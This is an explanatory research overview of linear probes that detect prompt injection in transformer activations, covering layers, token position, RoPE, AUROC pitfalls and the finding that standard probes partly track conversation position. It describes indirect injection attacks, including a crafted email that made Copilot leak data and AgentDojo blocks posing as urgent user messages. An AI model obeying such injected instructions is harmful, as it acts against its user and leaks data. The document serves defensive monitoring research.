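# How layer and token position affect whether prompt content can be read linearly from transformer activations

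## What does it mean to read prompt content from a model's activations?

A large language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, for every piece of text in its prompt and uses them to predict the next word. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can inspect these numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list and estimates whether the prompt has some property. Here, the property is whether the prompt contains a prompt injection, which is an instruction, placed in material the model reads, to do something its user did not request.

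A probe that detected injections reliably would need little extra compute, because it reuses computation the model performs anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, note that the AI company Anthropic already runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products. A probe's performance depends on which part of the computation it reads, where the injected text sits, and whether something other than the injection distinguishes injected examples from clean ones.

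### Prompt injection, and what counts as exposure

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct prompt injection, where the malicious instruction is in the user's own prompt, from indirect prompt injection, where it is in an outside source that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection is the main worry for agents, which are models that call tools on a user's behalf and read the results. Kale and Vishwanath describe a case in which a single crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send internal data to an attacker without a click from the user. The weakness comes from how models process text. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) points out that trusted instructions and untrusted documents pass through the same layers in one sequence, with no hard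 boundary between them.

Plenty of harmless text looks like an injection. An email that asks its reader to bring a laptop to a workshop, for example, contains an instruction meant for a human. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection only when it asks the agent for something other than what its user requested, so a detector that responds to imperative phrasing will raise false alarms.

Several of the experiments use data from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for testing agents under attack. It simulates an office workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive), a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, each with its own tools and dummy data. Some of the dummy data contains slots for the attacker's text. A user task is something the user wants done, such as paying a bill, and an injection task is something the attacker wants done, such as a transfer to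 the attacker's account. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and pairing them within each environment gives 629 security cases. The benchmark decides whether an attack worked by using ordinary code to check the state of the simulated bank or inbox, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge.

Those checks record whether the model obeys injected instructions. Most probes for injection are trained to detect exposure instead, meaning that the model has just read injected text, whether or not it obeys. Dong and colleagues label an agent's turn positive if the latest tool result contains an injected attack and negative otherwise. Kale and Vishwanath label moments the same way, but under the attack wording used in their tests, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs.

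Only the latest tool output determines the label. If the agent opens a poisoned bill and then calls another tool that returns clean text, the new moment counts as negative, even though the injected sentence is still in the prompt.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fixed marker tokens, which make up the chat template, separate system, user, tool and assistant text. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this process in terms of a residual stream, following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has one running vector, and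 every layer adds to it. Write h(i, l) for the vector of token i after layer l. Leaving out a rescaling step, the update is

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(i, l) + MLP(i, l)

and h(i, l) is what "activation" means from here on. Because layers add their output, attention heads can recover what an earlier layer wrote at some token many layers later, a property on which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds its analysis. Recovery is not certain, since a later layer can also add something that cancels the earlier contribution.

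The MLP, a small neural network, works on each token's vector separately. Attention brings in information from other tokens. For token i, each attention head assigns a weight a(i, j) to every token j up to and including i, and the weights sum to one. The head then forms a weighted sum:

head(i) = Σ a(i, j) · V h(j, l−1), over all j ≤ i

where V is a matrix the model learned in training. The limit j ≤ i is the causal mask. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026), which takes a one-layer model apart, states it as a rule that the weight is zero for every token after i. An activation therefore depends on its own token and on earlier tokens, and on nothing later.

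In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no chain of attention weights leads from a span of text to a later token, a small change to the span has no effect on that token's activation. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the text. This gives information a second route between tokens, but still only forward.

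### The grid of layers by tokens

The activations for one prompt form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A model with 36 layers, such as Qwen3-8B, produces 72,000 activations for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, and a typical probe reads one of them.

In an AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, and the agent has opened the file. The bill has an injected sentence partway through, with an instruction to send money to another account. The rest of the bill comes after that sentence, followed by the marker that opens the agent's reply. The table shows which cells can contain information about the words of the injected sentence.

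| | User's request | Bill before the injection | Injected sentence | Bill after the injection | Marker that opens the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | No | No | Each token, about itself only | No | No |
| After layer 1 | No | No | Each token, about itself and the sentence so far | Possibly | Possibly |
| After later layers | No | No | The same, in further processed form | Possibly, also by way of tokens in between | Possibly, also by way of tokens in between |

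The two left-hand columns are empty at every depth because prompts that are identical up to the injection also have identical activations up to that point, so no probe can find the injection there. Within the injected sentence, each token's activations can reflect only the text up to and including that token, so only the last token's can reflect the whole sentence.

The architecture guarantees only "possibly" for the columns on the right, because attention has to carry the information there and a head may put its weight elsewhere. Some models also have sliding-window layers, which set attention weights to zero beyond a fixed distance, so information from further back has to travel in several hops. But a small attention weight doesn't prove that the information failed to get across. Xu and colleagues show that a piece of text can determine a model's output even when the output position attends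 to it only weakly.

### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. If h = (1.2, 0.4), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the score is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of about 0.82. Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

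Logistic regression chooses w and b so that the probe gives labeled examples of injection probabilities near one and the rest probabilities near zero. It minimizes the average of −log p over the examples, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes raise the average far more than unconfident ones. The language model stays fixed during training. Dong and colleagues train a separate probe at every layer and test it on attacks, tasks and system prompts absent from its training data. A property is linearly decodable when a probe predicts it better than chance on data it was not trained on.

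Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a weighted sum can be enough to read a nonlinear model's activations because the model's own parts pass information through linear maps. This happens both when attention copies a vector and when the final layer converts a vector into next-word scores. Whatever passes through such a map must lie along directions that do not change with context. Their theorem assumes that a linear map can decode the feature in question, so whether one can decode prompt injection has to be measured.

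In the same work, Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In some runs the model answered about 95% of the problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20% right. The activations contained the information, but mostly in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. A failed linear probe therefore shows that a property is hard to read linearly at that layer and token position, but not that it is absent.

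### Ranking and thresholds

A monitor needs a cutoff score above which it raises an alarm. The default is zero, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Researchers usually report the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Suppose a probe gives four prompts with injections the probabilities 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.78, and gives four clean prompts 0.88, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.30. The top three injected prompts each score higher than all four clean ones, and the last scores higher than two. The injected prompt therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. Yet at the default threshold the probe flags three of the four clean prompts. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe whose scores all run high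 can rank prompts well and still flag nearly every one. With a cutoff of 0.89, this probe would raise no false alarms and still catch three of the four injections.

Kale and Vishwanath found almost exactly this pattern. They compared each attack with its clean twin, which is the same moment of the same task without the injected text. Probes they trained in the usual way reached a median AUROC of 0.87 across six models, but at the default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, partly because such probes also respond to how far the conversation has advanced.

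The choice of threshold strongly affects how many false alarms a monitor raises and how many attacks it catches. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many tool outputs a monitor would send to a slower second check if 1% of all outputs carried an attack. In applications the probe had seen in training, the monitor would send a median of 315,000 per million at the default threshold, of which at most 10,000 could be real attacks. With a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, it would send about 20,000. But it also caught fewer of the attacks that had actually fooled the agent, a median of 79% compared with 100% at the default threshold. AUROC alone doesn't show where on this tradeoff a deployed monitor would sit.

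### Three meanings of "position"

Studies of injection probes use the word "position" for different things. Dong and colleagues use "token position" for the token whose activation the probe reads (the readout position). Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, study an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. They use "position" for where they place the injected text (the content position) and another term for the tokens they read. Kale and Vishwanath use "position" for the place in the conversation, counted in steps, messages and tool outputs (the conversation position).

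In the banking example, the readout position is the marker that opens the reply, the content position is the middle of the bill, and the conversation position is the moment after the first tool output. Each can change while the other two stay the same. A researcher could read the bill's last token instead of the marker. An attacker could move the sentence to the last line of the bill. Or the agent could check the account balance before it opens the bill, which would make the bill the second tool output and also move all the later text further from the start of the prompt. A claim that "position matters" could be about any of these changes, so it needs evidence about the specific one it refers to.

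### Readable does not mean used

Decodability alone does not show that the model uses the information. Logistic regression chooses w to separate the labels, regardless of how later layers use the activation. The direction it finds may be one that later layers use, a by-product that they don't use, or a correlate of the injection, such as the extra length the injection adds to a tool output.

Xu and colleagues show that a model can process text without using it. They studied calls to language models in the code of more than 2,000 families of open-source repositories, where programs fill slots in a prompt with documents or user queries. In one call, the model attended to a delimiter that had no effect on its answer. Overall, 12–14% of the filled slots had no visible effect on the output, although the model attends to every slot at least a little. A probe can likewise detect a trace of injected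 text in an agent that continues with its user's task, so behavioral tests are needed to show that the trace affects what the agent does.

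## How does the place of text in a prompt shape later activations?

In the banking example, an attacker could put the injected sentence in the first line of the bill or in the last. Even with the same wording, the activation at the marker that opens the agent's reply might differ between the two. A probe trained on one kind of bill works on the other only if the model represents the sentence similarly at that marker in both. That similarity depends on how position enters the activations and how it combines with content there.

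### How position enters an activation

Attention by itself ignores word order, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so a model needs some other source of information about order. If every token could attend to every other and nothing marked their positions, "dog" would get the same activation in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). To set its attention weights, an attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. A larger dot product between the query and a key gives that key's token a larger weight. Before the dot product, RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position in the prompt.

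If a query and a key both equal (1, 0) and are rotated by 30° per token, a query at token 10 has an angle of 300° and a key at token 8 has an angle of 240°, so their dot product is cos 60° = 0.5. At tokens 110 and 108 the vectors are again 60° apart, and the dot product is the same. Moving the key one token closer raises it to 0.87, and moving it one token further away lowers it to 0. The dot product therefore depends on the distance between the two tokens, not on their absolute positions in the prompt. Real heads split their queries and keys into many pairs of numbers and rotate each pair at a different speed. The fast pairs separate neighboring tokens, and the slow ones separate tokens thousands apart.

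RoPE affects an activation only by changing how much each earlier token contributes to it. It does not change the value vectors (the V h(j) terms in the attention formula) or add anything to the activation directly. Some older models, such as GPT-2, instead add a position vector to every token's embedding.

The causal mask also supplies information about position, even in a layer with no positional encoding. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every token it can see, and its value is 1 for the first token of the prompt and 0 for all others. Its output at token i is then 1/i, which later layers can use to estimate the token's position. This estimate is coarse in long prompts because the outputs for neighboring tokens become nearly equal. Tokens 10 and 11 get 0.100 and 0.091, while tokens 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only about a millionth.

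Models combine these mechanisms in different ways. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) compares 22 open-weight models from eight families. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 apply RoPE in every layer. SmolLM3 and Command R7B omit it from one layer in four, called a NoPE ("no positional encoding") layer. In Command R7B, the other layers use sliding-window attention, so the layers with RoPE attend to only a limited stretch of text. Its NoPE layers attend to the whole prompt, but they have to get position from the causal mask or from the output of the windowed layers.

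### How well a probe can read position itself

In a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters, linear probes could read a token's position in a passage, but much less accurately than its identity. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), who trained the model for *Through the Bottleneck*, divided the positions in 128-token passages into 16 bins, so a random guess would be right 6.25% of the time. At layer 12, a probe on the full activation chose the correct bin 37.2% of the time. A probe for the token's identity on the same activations was right 96.5% of the time, out of a vocabulary of 32,768.

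The model uses multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek. It compresses each token's activation into a short vector, here 128 numbers instead of 512, and rebuilds the keys and values of all heads from that. It carries position separately, in a rotated part of the key that bypasses the short vector. S and colleagues tested whether the short vector therefore holds only content. A probe for position reached 21.7% on it at layer 12, more than three times chance, though they describe this as barely above chance. Even the lowest figure among the eight layers they probed, 13%, is about twice chance. The activation being compressed already contains positional information from earlier layers, and some of it gets through, so even a design meant to keep position and content apart does so only partly.

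In more regular text, position can be far easier to read. Enouen and Galhotra probed three 665-million-parameter models that other researchers had trained with the same settings except for attention span and positional encoding. The first uses RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second alternates full-attention layers with layers that attend to only 128 tokens, and uses RoPE in both. The third alternates in the same way but doesn't use RoPE in the full-attention layers. Each prompt lists 20 statements of the form "the hat is in Box D", and the probe reads the activation at the box letter, halfway through the model's 30 layers.

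One probe predicts the statement's place in the list, from 1 to 20, where chance accuracy is 5%. As a control, another predicts which of 82 objects the statement names, where chance accuracy is about 1.2%. The objects appear in a random order in each prompt, because if the hat always came third, a probe could name it by recognizing third place. The table gives accuracy on new prompts for versions of the models trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens and then extended to 32,000.

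| Model | Place, 16K | Object, 16K | Place, 32K | Object, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8% | 99.0% | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Sliding windows, RoPE in every layer | 91.6% | 98.8% | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Sliding windows, RoPE only in those layers | 82.7% | 99.4% | 83.9% | 99.5% |

Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers makes place harder to read but barely affects how well the object can be read. Even then, the probe finds the right place more than 80% of the time. These figures are much higher than those of S and colleagues, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. A model can count the items in a list of near-identical statements, whereas the tokens in a story have no such numbering.

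Enouen and Galhotra copied activations from one prompt into another and showed that models also use this information. Both prompts listed objects and boxes, then asked which box held a certain object. The lists differed so that the model's answer revealed what the copied activation contained. If it contained a place, such as "first", the model would name the first box in the new list. If it contained the object, the model would name the box that held that object in the new list. A direct pointer to the original box would produce a third answer. The answer based on place was the most common in all 13 models with RoPE in every layer, and Qwen2.5 72B gave it in 46% of trials. It was not the most common in any of the nine models with mixed encodings. A probe that responds to place can therefore be responding to something that affects the model's output.

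### If position adds to content

Suppose an activation is the sum of a content vector c and a position vector p, so that h = c + p. The probe's score is then

w·h + b = w·c + w·p + b

and the term w·p shifts every score at a given place by the same amount, whatever the text there.

Let injected text have c = (1, 0) and clean text c = (0, 0). Let the early place in the document have p = (0, 0) and the late place p = (1, 1). A probe trained only on early text might have w = (2, 0) and b = −1. It gives these scores:

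| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | h = (1, 0), score 1 | h = (2, 1), score 3 |
| Clean | h = (0, 0), score −1 | h = (1, 1), score 1 |

The content direction transfers, since injected text scores 2 points above clean text at both places, but the usual cutoff of zero works only at the early place. There the probe classifies all text correctly, while at the late place it flags all clean text. If the late place had p = (−1, 1) instead, the late scores would be −1 and −3, and the probe would miss every late injection.

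Computing AUROC separately for each place would hide this problem, because the ranking is perfect at both. Pooling the two lowers AUROC to 0.875, because early injected text and late clean text both score 1. Kale and Vishwanath's probes showed the symptom this model predicts, since they ranked attacks well but also flagged most of the clean twins. In their case, however, position was how far the conversation had advanced.

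Training the probe on text from both places solves the problem in this example. A probe with w = (2, −2) and b = −1 scores every injected text 1 and every clean text −1, because w is perpendicular to the shift p between the two places (w·p = 0). No such probe exists if the shift points exactly along the content direction. With p = (1, 0), for example, clean text at the late place would have the same activation as injected text at the early one.

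### If position and content are bound together

A simple sum of vectors can't describe an activation that summarizes several pieces of text in order. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the example of a network that has to reverse the sequence 2, 1, 7. If its activation were the sum of three number vectors and three position vectors, the sequence 2, 7, 1 would produce the same activation, so the network could not reverse both correctly.

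A tensor product keeps track of which content is at which place. It multiplies every entry of a content vector f by every entry of a position vector r. For f = (f₁, f₂) and r = (r₁, r₂), the result is

f ⊗ r = (f₁r₁, f₁r₂, f₂r₁, f₂r₂)

and the activation is the sum of such products, one for each item. Let injected text be f = (1, 0) and clean text f = (0, 1), and give the two places position vectors at right angles to each other:

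| | Early, r = (1, 0) | Late, r = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Clean | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A probe trained on early text can separate the two cases with w = (1, 0, −1, 0) and b = 0, which gives scores of 1 and −1. The second and fourth entries are zero in all its training examples, so training that starts from zero weights leaves those two weights at zero. On late text, injected and clean examples then both score exactly 0, so the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them.

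Position vectors don't have to be at right angles. If they have length one, this probe's score at a new place is its old score times the dot product of the old and new position vectors. If the late place had r = (0.6, 0.8), the scores would shrink to 0.6 and −0.6, and the probe would still work. With r = (−1, 0), the signs would flip, and the probe would rank every clean text above every injected one.

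Here too, training at both places solves the problem. The weights (1, 1, −1, −1) give 1 for injected text and −1 for clean text at either place. High accuracy from a probe trained on all places therefore fits both accounts. Enouen and Galhotra's object probe is an example, since its training data covers all 20 places in the list. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to train a probe at some places and test it at others.

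### The evidence for binding

Zhang and McCoy first tested the tensor-product account on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward. The networks learned to copy or reverse sequences of six items drawn from a vocabulary of 20. Zhang and McCoy then fitted a formula that takes the tensor product of each item and its position, adds up the products and applies a linear map. The formula's output explained about 94% of the variance in the networks' final summaries. When the researchers replaced a network's real summary with this output, the network still produced the correct items 99.97% of the time.

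The formula also yields linear probes without further training. The probe for the item at place j multiplies the summary by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the position vector for j and 0 with every other position vector. This is a weighted sum, so the probe is linear. For a plain recurrent network trained to copy, the derived probe identified the second item 95.3% of the time, compared with 100% for a trained probe. Where trained probes did badly, the derived ones usually did too. For example, in a gated recurrent network (GRU) trained to reverse sequences, the trained probe identified the first item 58.7% of the time and the derived one 57.3%.

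In transformers, Zhang and McCoy tested grammatical roles (subject, verb and object) instead of places in a list. They read the final-layer activation at the period in sentences such as "the linguist will see the chef." The formula explained 71% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, 64% in OLMo-2-13B and 74% in GPT-OSS-20B. They also used it to predict how an activation would change if the sentence had a different subject. Inserting the predicted activation had almost the same effect on the model's next word as inserting the real one, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three models.

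These results rule out a simple sum of words, which would be the same for "the linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist". They are weaker evidence that content and role combine specifically as a tensor product. The formula for the transformers has 256 numbers per word and 4 per role, while the sentences use only 82 words and 3 roles. These dimensions are large enough for the linear map to assign an unrelated vector to every pairing of word and role, so a good fit doesn't show that the vectors for "chef" as subject and "chef" as object are related. In an exploratory experiment, Zhang and McCoy left some pairings out of the formula's training data and found that it still described them, which is better evidence for a tensor product.

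The important quantity for injection probes is the angle between the position vectors of different places, which these experiments do not measure in a transformer. Zhang and McCoy also trained and tested a separate probe for each place, so the accuracies don't show how well a probe trained on one place would do on another.

### Are early, middle and late text equally readable?

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, tested how well a probe on the last token of a prompt, after the question, could predict the position of the relevant text. One task lists 35 pairs of random keys and values and asks for the value of one key. The other gives 13 documents and a question that one of them answers. The averages below cover five transformers, nine state-space models and six hybrids of the two, each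 at its best layer.

| | Pairs: middle of the list | Pairs: all places | Documents: middle | Documents: all places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 88.2% | 94.2% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| State-space models | 40.7% | 65.0% | 15.2% | 43.1% |
| Hybrids | 98.2% | 99.0% | 43.2% | 60.1% |
| Chance | 9.1% | 9.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

When the relevant text came last, all three families averaged over 90% on both tasks, except that the hybrids averaged 87.5% on documents. When it came in the middle on the document task, the transformers dropped to about half, and the state-space models were close to chance. The probes stayed near chance with shuffled labels, so the differences are unlikely to come from the probes fitting noise.

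A state-space layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, and older text fades from it as new text arrives. If a layer kept 99% of its summary at each token, the contribution of a token 500 steps back would shrink to less than 1% of its original size. Hoang and colleagues found the largest gap between transformers and state-space models in the middle of the prompt, which fading alone doesn't explain, because it would make the beginning hardest to locate. They also point to the size of the summary, which limits how many independent combinations of earlier text a layer can pass on. A few attention layers can close much of the gap. Mamba2Attn, a hybrid with attention in 6 of its 64 layers, reached 99.9% on the pairs, compared with 79.8% for Mamba2, a state-space model of the same size.

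The probe in these experiments predicts the position of the relevant text, not its content. It could confuse a middle item with a neighbor on either side, while the first and last items have only one neighbor each, so some of the drop in the middle could reflect confusion between adjacent positions with the content still intact. The question also directs the model to the relevant text by repeating the key or asking about the document's subject, whereas a user's request doesn't point to an injected instruction this way.

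How well a probe can read an item also depends on what the network has to do with the text. In Zhang and McCoy's long short-term memory networks (LSTMs, another recurrent design), a trained probe read the first item 100% of the time when the network had to copy the sequence, but only 65.9% of the time when it had to reverse it. The probe read the last item 96.2% of the time for copying and 100% for reversing. In both tasks, the item that the network had to output first was the easiest to read. The networks made no mistakes on either task, so they had kept all six items, though some in a form that a weighted sum could not fully recover. The pattern of readability across early, middle and late positions on one task may therefore not hold for another.

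### Locating an altered sentence

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, kept the text the same to avoid differences in wording. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences and added a vector to the model's activations at every word of one sentence. A probe at the last token of the prompt then predicted which sentence they had altered, with chance at 11.1%. Unlike a prompt injection, the vector contains no instruction, and nobody could produce it by writing text in a document. The experiment measures only whether the location of a disturbance can be read from activations later in the prompt.

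The researchers added a vector four times as long as a typical activation after the first layer of the trained model. A probe at layer 24 then identified the altered sentence 99.1% of the time, and the model named it 89.6% of the time when asked. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe had already reached 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 of the trained model instead, accuracy fell to 83.1% for the probe and 37.7% for the model.

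Part of the trace is present before the model is trained. With the same settings, the probe scored 37.2% on OLMo's weights from before the first training step. Rubin and colleagues then built three more networks with random weights, removed the instructions and the question from the prompt, and put neutral text after the nine sentences. They trained separate probes on tokens at increasing distances from the end of the list. The table shows average accuracy by distance and by the added vector's length relative to a typical activation.

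| Distance from the list | No vector | Length 1 | Length 4 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 11.5% | 12.2% | 27.4% | 31.5% |
| 16 tokens | 11.3% | 13.1% | 26.9% | 29.8% |
| 64 tokens | 11.9% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| 256 tokens | 10.9% | 11.5% | 19.1% | 21.5% |

The trace weakens with distance but is still there 256 tokens later, and it doesn't come only from the last sentence, the one closest to the readout position. With the longest vector, accuracy for the first eight sentences was 30.6% right after the list and 21.9% after 256 tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the altered words to all later tokens, the disturbance at the readout positions disappeared completely, as expected if attention is the only route. When the vector was only as long as a typical activation, accuracy was barely above chance, so a disturbance has to be large for an untrained network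 to carry a readable trace of its place.

Distance appeared to have a stronger effect in the trained model. With a vector of length 4 and no question in the prompt, a probe right after the list scored 53.0%, but one 256 tokens later scored 14.8%, about the same as the 14.1% reached there without a vector. Rubin and colleagues could not explain why the scores without a vector were above chance, so they draw no conclusion about how training changes the spread of the trace.

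The probes also depended on the format of the list. In the untrained networks, probes trained on numbered sentences scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but between 11.1% and 12.2% on the same text without the numbers. Removing the numbers also shortens the prompt and moves every later token, so the drop could come from the change in format or the change in position. Real documents vary in both format and position, so a probe trained on injections in one layout may fail in another even if the trace is still readable.

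None of these five studies tests a probe on the same injected instruction at different places in a document. Their results give reason to expect that the probe's performance would vary with position, especially between the middle and the end of a long prompt, but they don't show by how much. They also don't show whether a probe at the reply marker would detect the attacker's sentence equally well in the first and last lines of the bill.

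## Can a probe detect injections by tracking position in the conversation?

An agent may read many tool outputs in one run, and any of them can contain an injection. If injections tend to arrive at particular points in the conversation, a probe can score well by recognizing those points, even if it barely responds to the injected text. Position here means where the tool output comes in the conversation, not where the injected text appears within that output. Kale and Vishwanath tested for this shortcut in six open-weight models working as AgentDojo agents.

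### The standard evaluation

Kale and Vishwanath call each point just before the agent acts a moment. The banking example might have four moments: after the user's request, after the agent opens the bill, after it checks the balance and after it makes the payment. Under the exposure label, only the moment after the agent opens the bill is positive. The evaluation they call standard uses this label for both training and test data, and takes its negatives from the other moments of attacked runs. Neither dataset includes clean runs, in which nobody plants an attack.

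Positives and negatives differ in more than whether they contain an injection. AgentDojo's attacks sit in fixed slots in its dummy data, so an injection reaches the agent only when it reads one of those slots. For example, an agent paying a bill has to open the file before it can do much else, so the moment of exposure is predictable. The moment before the first tool call can never be positive. Injected text also usually makes the tool output longer.

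An invented example shows how much the step number alone can give away. Suppose four attacks arrive at steps 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four negatives come from steps 2, 3, 4 and 5. A classifier gives earlier steps higher scores and ignores everything else. To compute its AUROC, compare every attack with every negative and count a tie as half:

- The attack at step 1 is earlier than all four negatives, which gives 4.
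- Each attack at step 2 ties with one negative and is earlier than three, which gives 3.5 each, or 7 together.
- The attack at step 3 is later than one negative, ties with one and is earlier than two, which gives 2.5.

The total is 13.5 out of 16, an AUROC of 0.84, even though the classifier uses no text. If the negatives are instead the clean twins of the four attacks, which by definition sit at the same steps (1, 2, 2 and 3), the total falls to 8 out of 16, an AUROC of 0.5. The same would happen if attacks came late, because training would then give later steps the higher scores.

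### A baseline that ignores the model

To measure this effect in real runs, Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven conversation statistics that don't require access to the model. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs combined.

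They tested this baseline and the probes in two settings. For "seen applications", they trained on half of the user tasks and half of the attacker tasks in all four AgentDojo environments, and tested mainly on attacks against the other user tasks. For "new applications", they trained on two environments and tested on the other two, for all six possible pairs.

In the standard evaluation, the seven statistics reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in seen applications and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. Probes built the usual way, which Kale and Vishwanath call standard probes, reached 0.97–1.00. The four position counts alone reached 0.80–0.86, and adding the lengths made up the difference between that and the score for all seven statistics. A researcher who saw only the probe's score would have no reason to suspect that a few counts could nearly match it.

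This result depends on how the benchmark places its attacks. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* tested a similar baseline on 80 runs of a single web agent, using a fixed rule to choose one injected step in each run. The baseline's four numbers were the step, the run length, the prompt length and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. When the injection appeared only in the screenshot and so barely changed the length of the text, the baseline reached only 0.614. When the injection was in the page's text or a tool output, the baseline reached 1.000, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. It was perfect in those cases because the extra length is zero at every clean step and positive at every injected one. A monitor in use would have no clean version to compare against, whereas Kale and Vishwanath's statistics are all available during an ordinary run, which makes their baseline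 a more realistic warning.

The baseline does much worse once position no longer differs. It reaches 0.65–0.75 against clean twins, which are usually shorter than the attacks, and 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes, which contain added text of similar length. With the cutoff set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the baseline caught a median of about 55% of the attacks that had fooled the agent in seen applications and about a third in new ones, while the standard probes caught 79% and 80%. The probes must therefore respond to something beyond these seven statistics, even though the baseline scores close to them in the standard evaluation.

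### Good rankings and frequent false alarms

A clean twin is a fair comparison only if it differs from its attack solely in the injected text. Kale and Vishwanath checked this for four models by replaying each clean run's tool calls with the injection slots filled. In 85–89% of pairs, the replay reproduced the attacked prompt token for token, because the injection usually had not yet had a chance to change what the agent did.

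In seen applications, as noted earlier, the standard probes had a median AUROC of 0.87 against twins and flagged 80% of them. In new applications the figures were 0.90 and 70%, so in both settings the probes detect part of the injection but still flag most twins. They did even worse on look-alikes. Many AgentDojo attacks come in a block that is presented as an important message from the user, addresses the model by name and ends with a signature. Kale and Vishwanath kept this block but replaced the attacker's request with a harmless notice, such as news that a planning review had moved to Friday. The standard probes flagged 98% of these look-alikes in seen applications and 94% in new ones. They also flagged 90% and 82%, respectively, of plain instructions meant for a human reader.

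A probe can rank attacks above their clean twins and still raise frequent false alarms if position adds to its score, as in the earlier example with early and late text. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts. The position part is +2 at moments when attacks usually arrive and −2 at other moments. The injection part is +2 when the agent has just read injected text and 0 otherwise. Attacks score 4 and the other moments of attacked runs score −2, so a cutoff of zero separates the training data perfectly. A clean twin scores 2 from position alone, which is below every attack but above the cutoff. No training example required a higher cutoff. Real scores vary from task to task, so some twins outrank some attacks, which lowers the AUROC from 1.0 to something like 0.87.

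If position causes the false alarms, they should be concentrated at moments when an attack would normally arrive, and they are. In seen applications, the standard probes flagged 18% to 35% of all tool outputs in clean runs, depending on the model, but 67% to 89% of the clean twins.

### Training on matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then changed the training data. For each attack in the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike as negatives. They also added every moment of the clean runs as negatives, so that the training data would include ordinary conversations at every step. As extra positives, they added the attacker's request without the block, because otherwise the block itself would still help predict the label. In seen applications, this added roughly 2,000–2,500 examples per model to the existing 17,000–24,000 or so.

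They also fitted the new probes with a more strongly regularized logistic regression. To separate the effect of the data from that of the fitting method, they trained the same regression on the standard data as well. The figures are medians over the six models, and the percentages are for the default threshold.

| Setting and probe | AUROC against twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged |
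|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen: standard probe | 0.87 | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Seen: regression, standard data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Seen: regression, matched negatives | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New: standard probe | 0.90 | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New: regression, standard data | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New: regression, matched negatives | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

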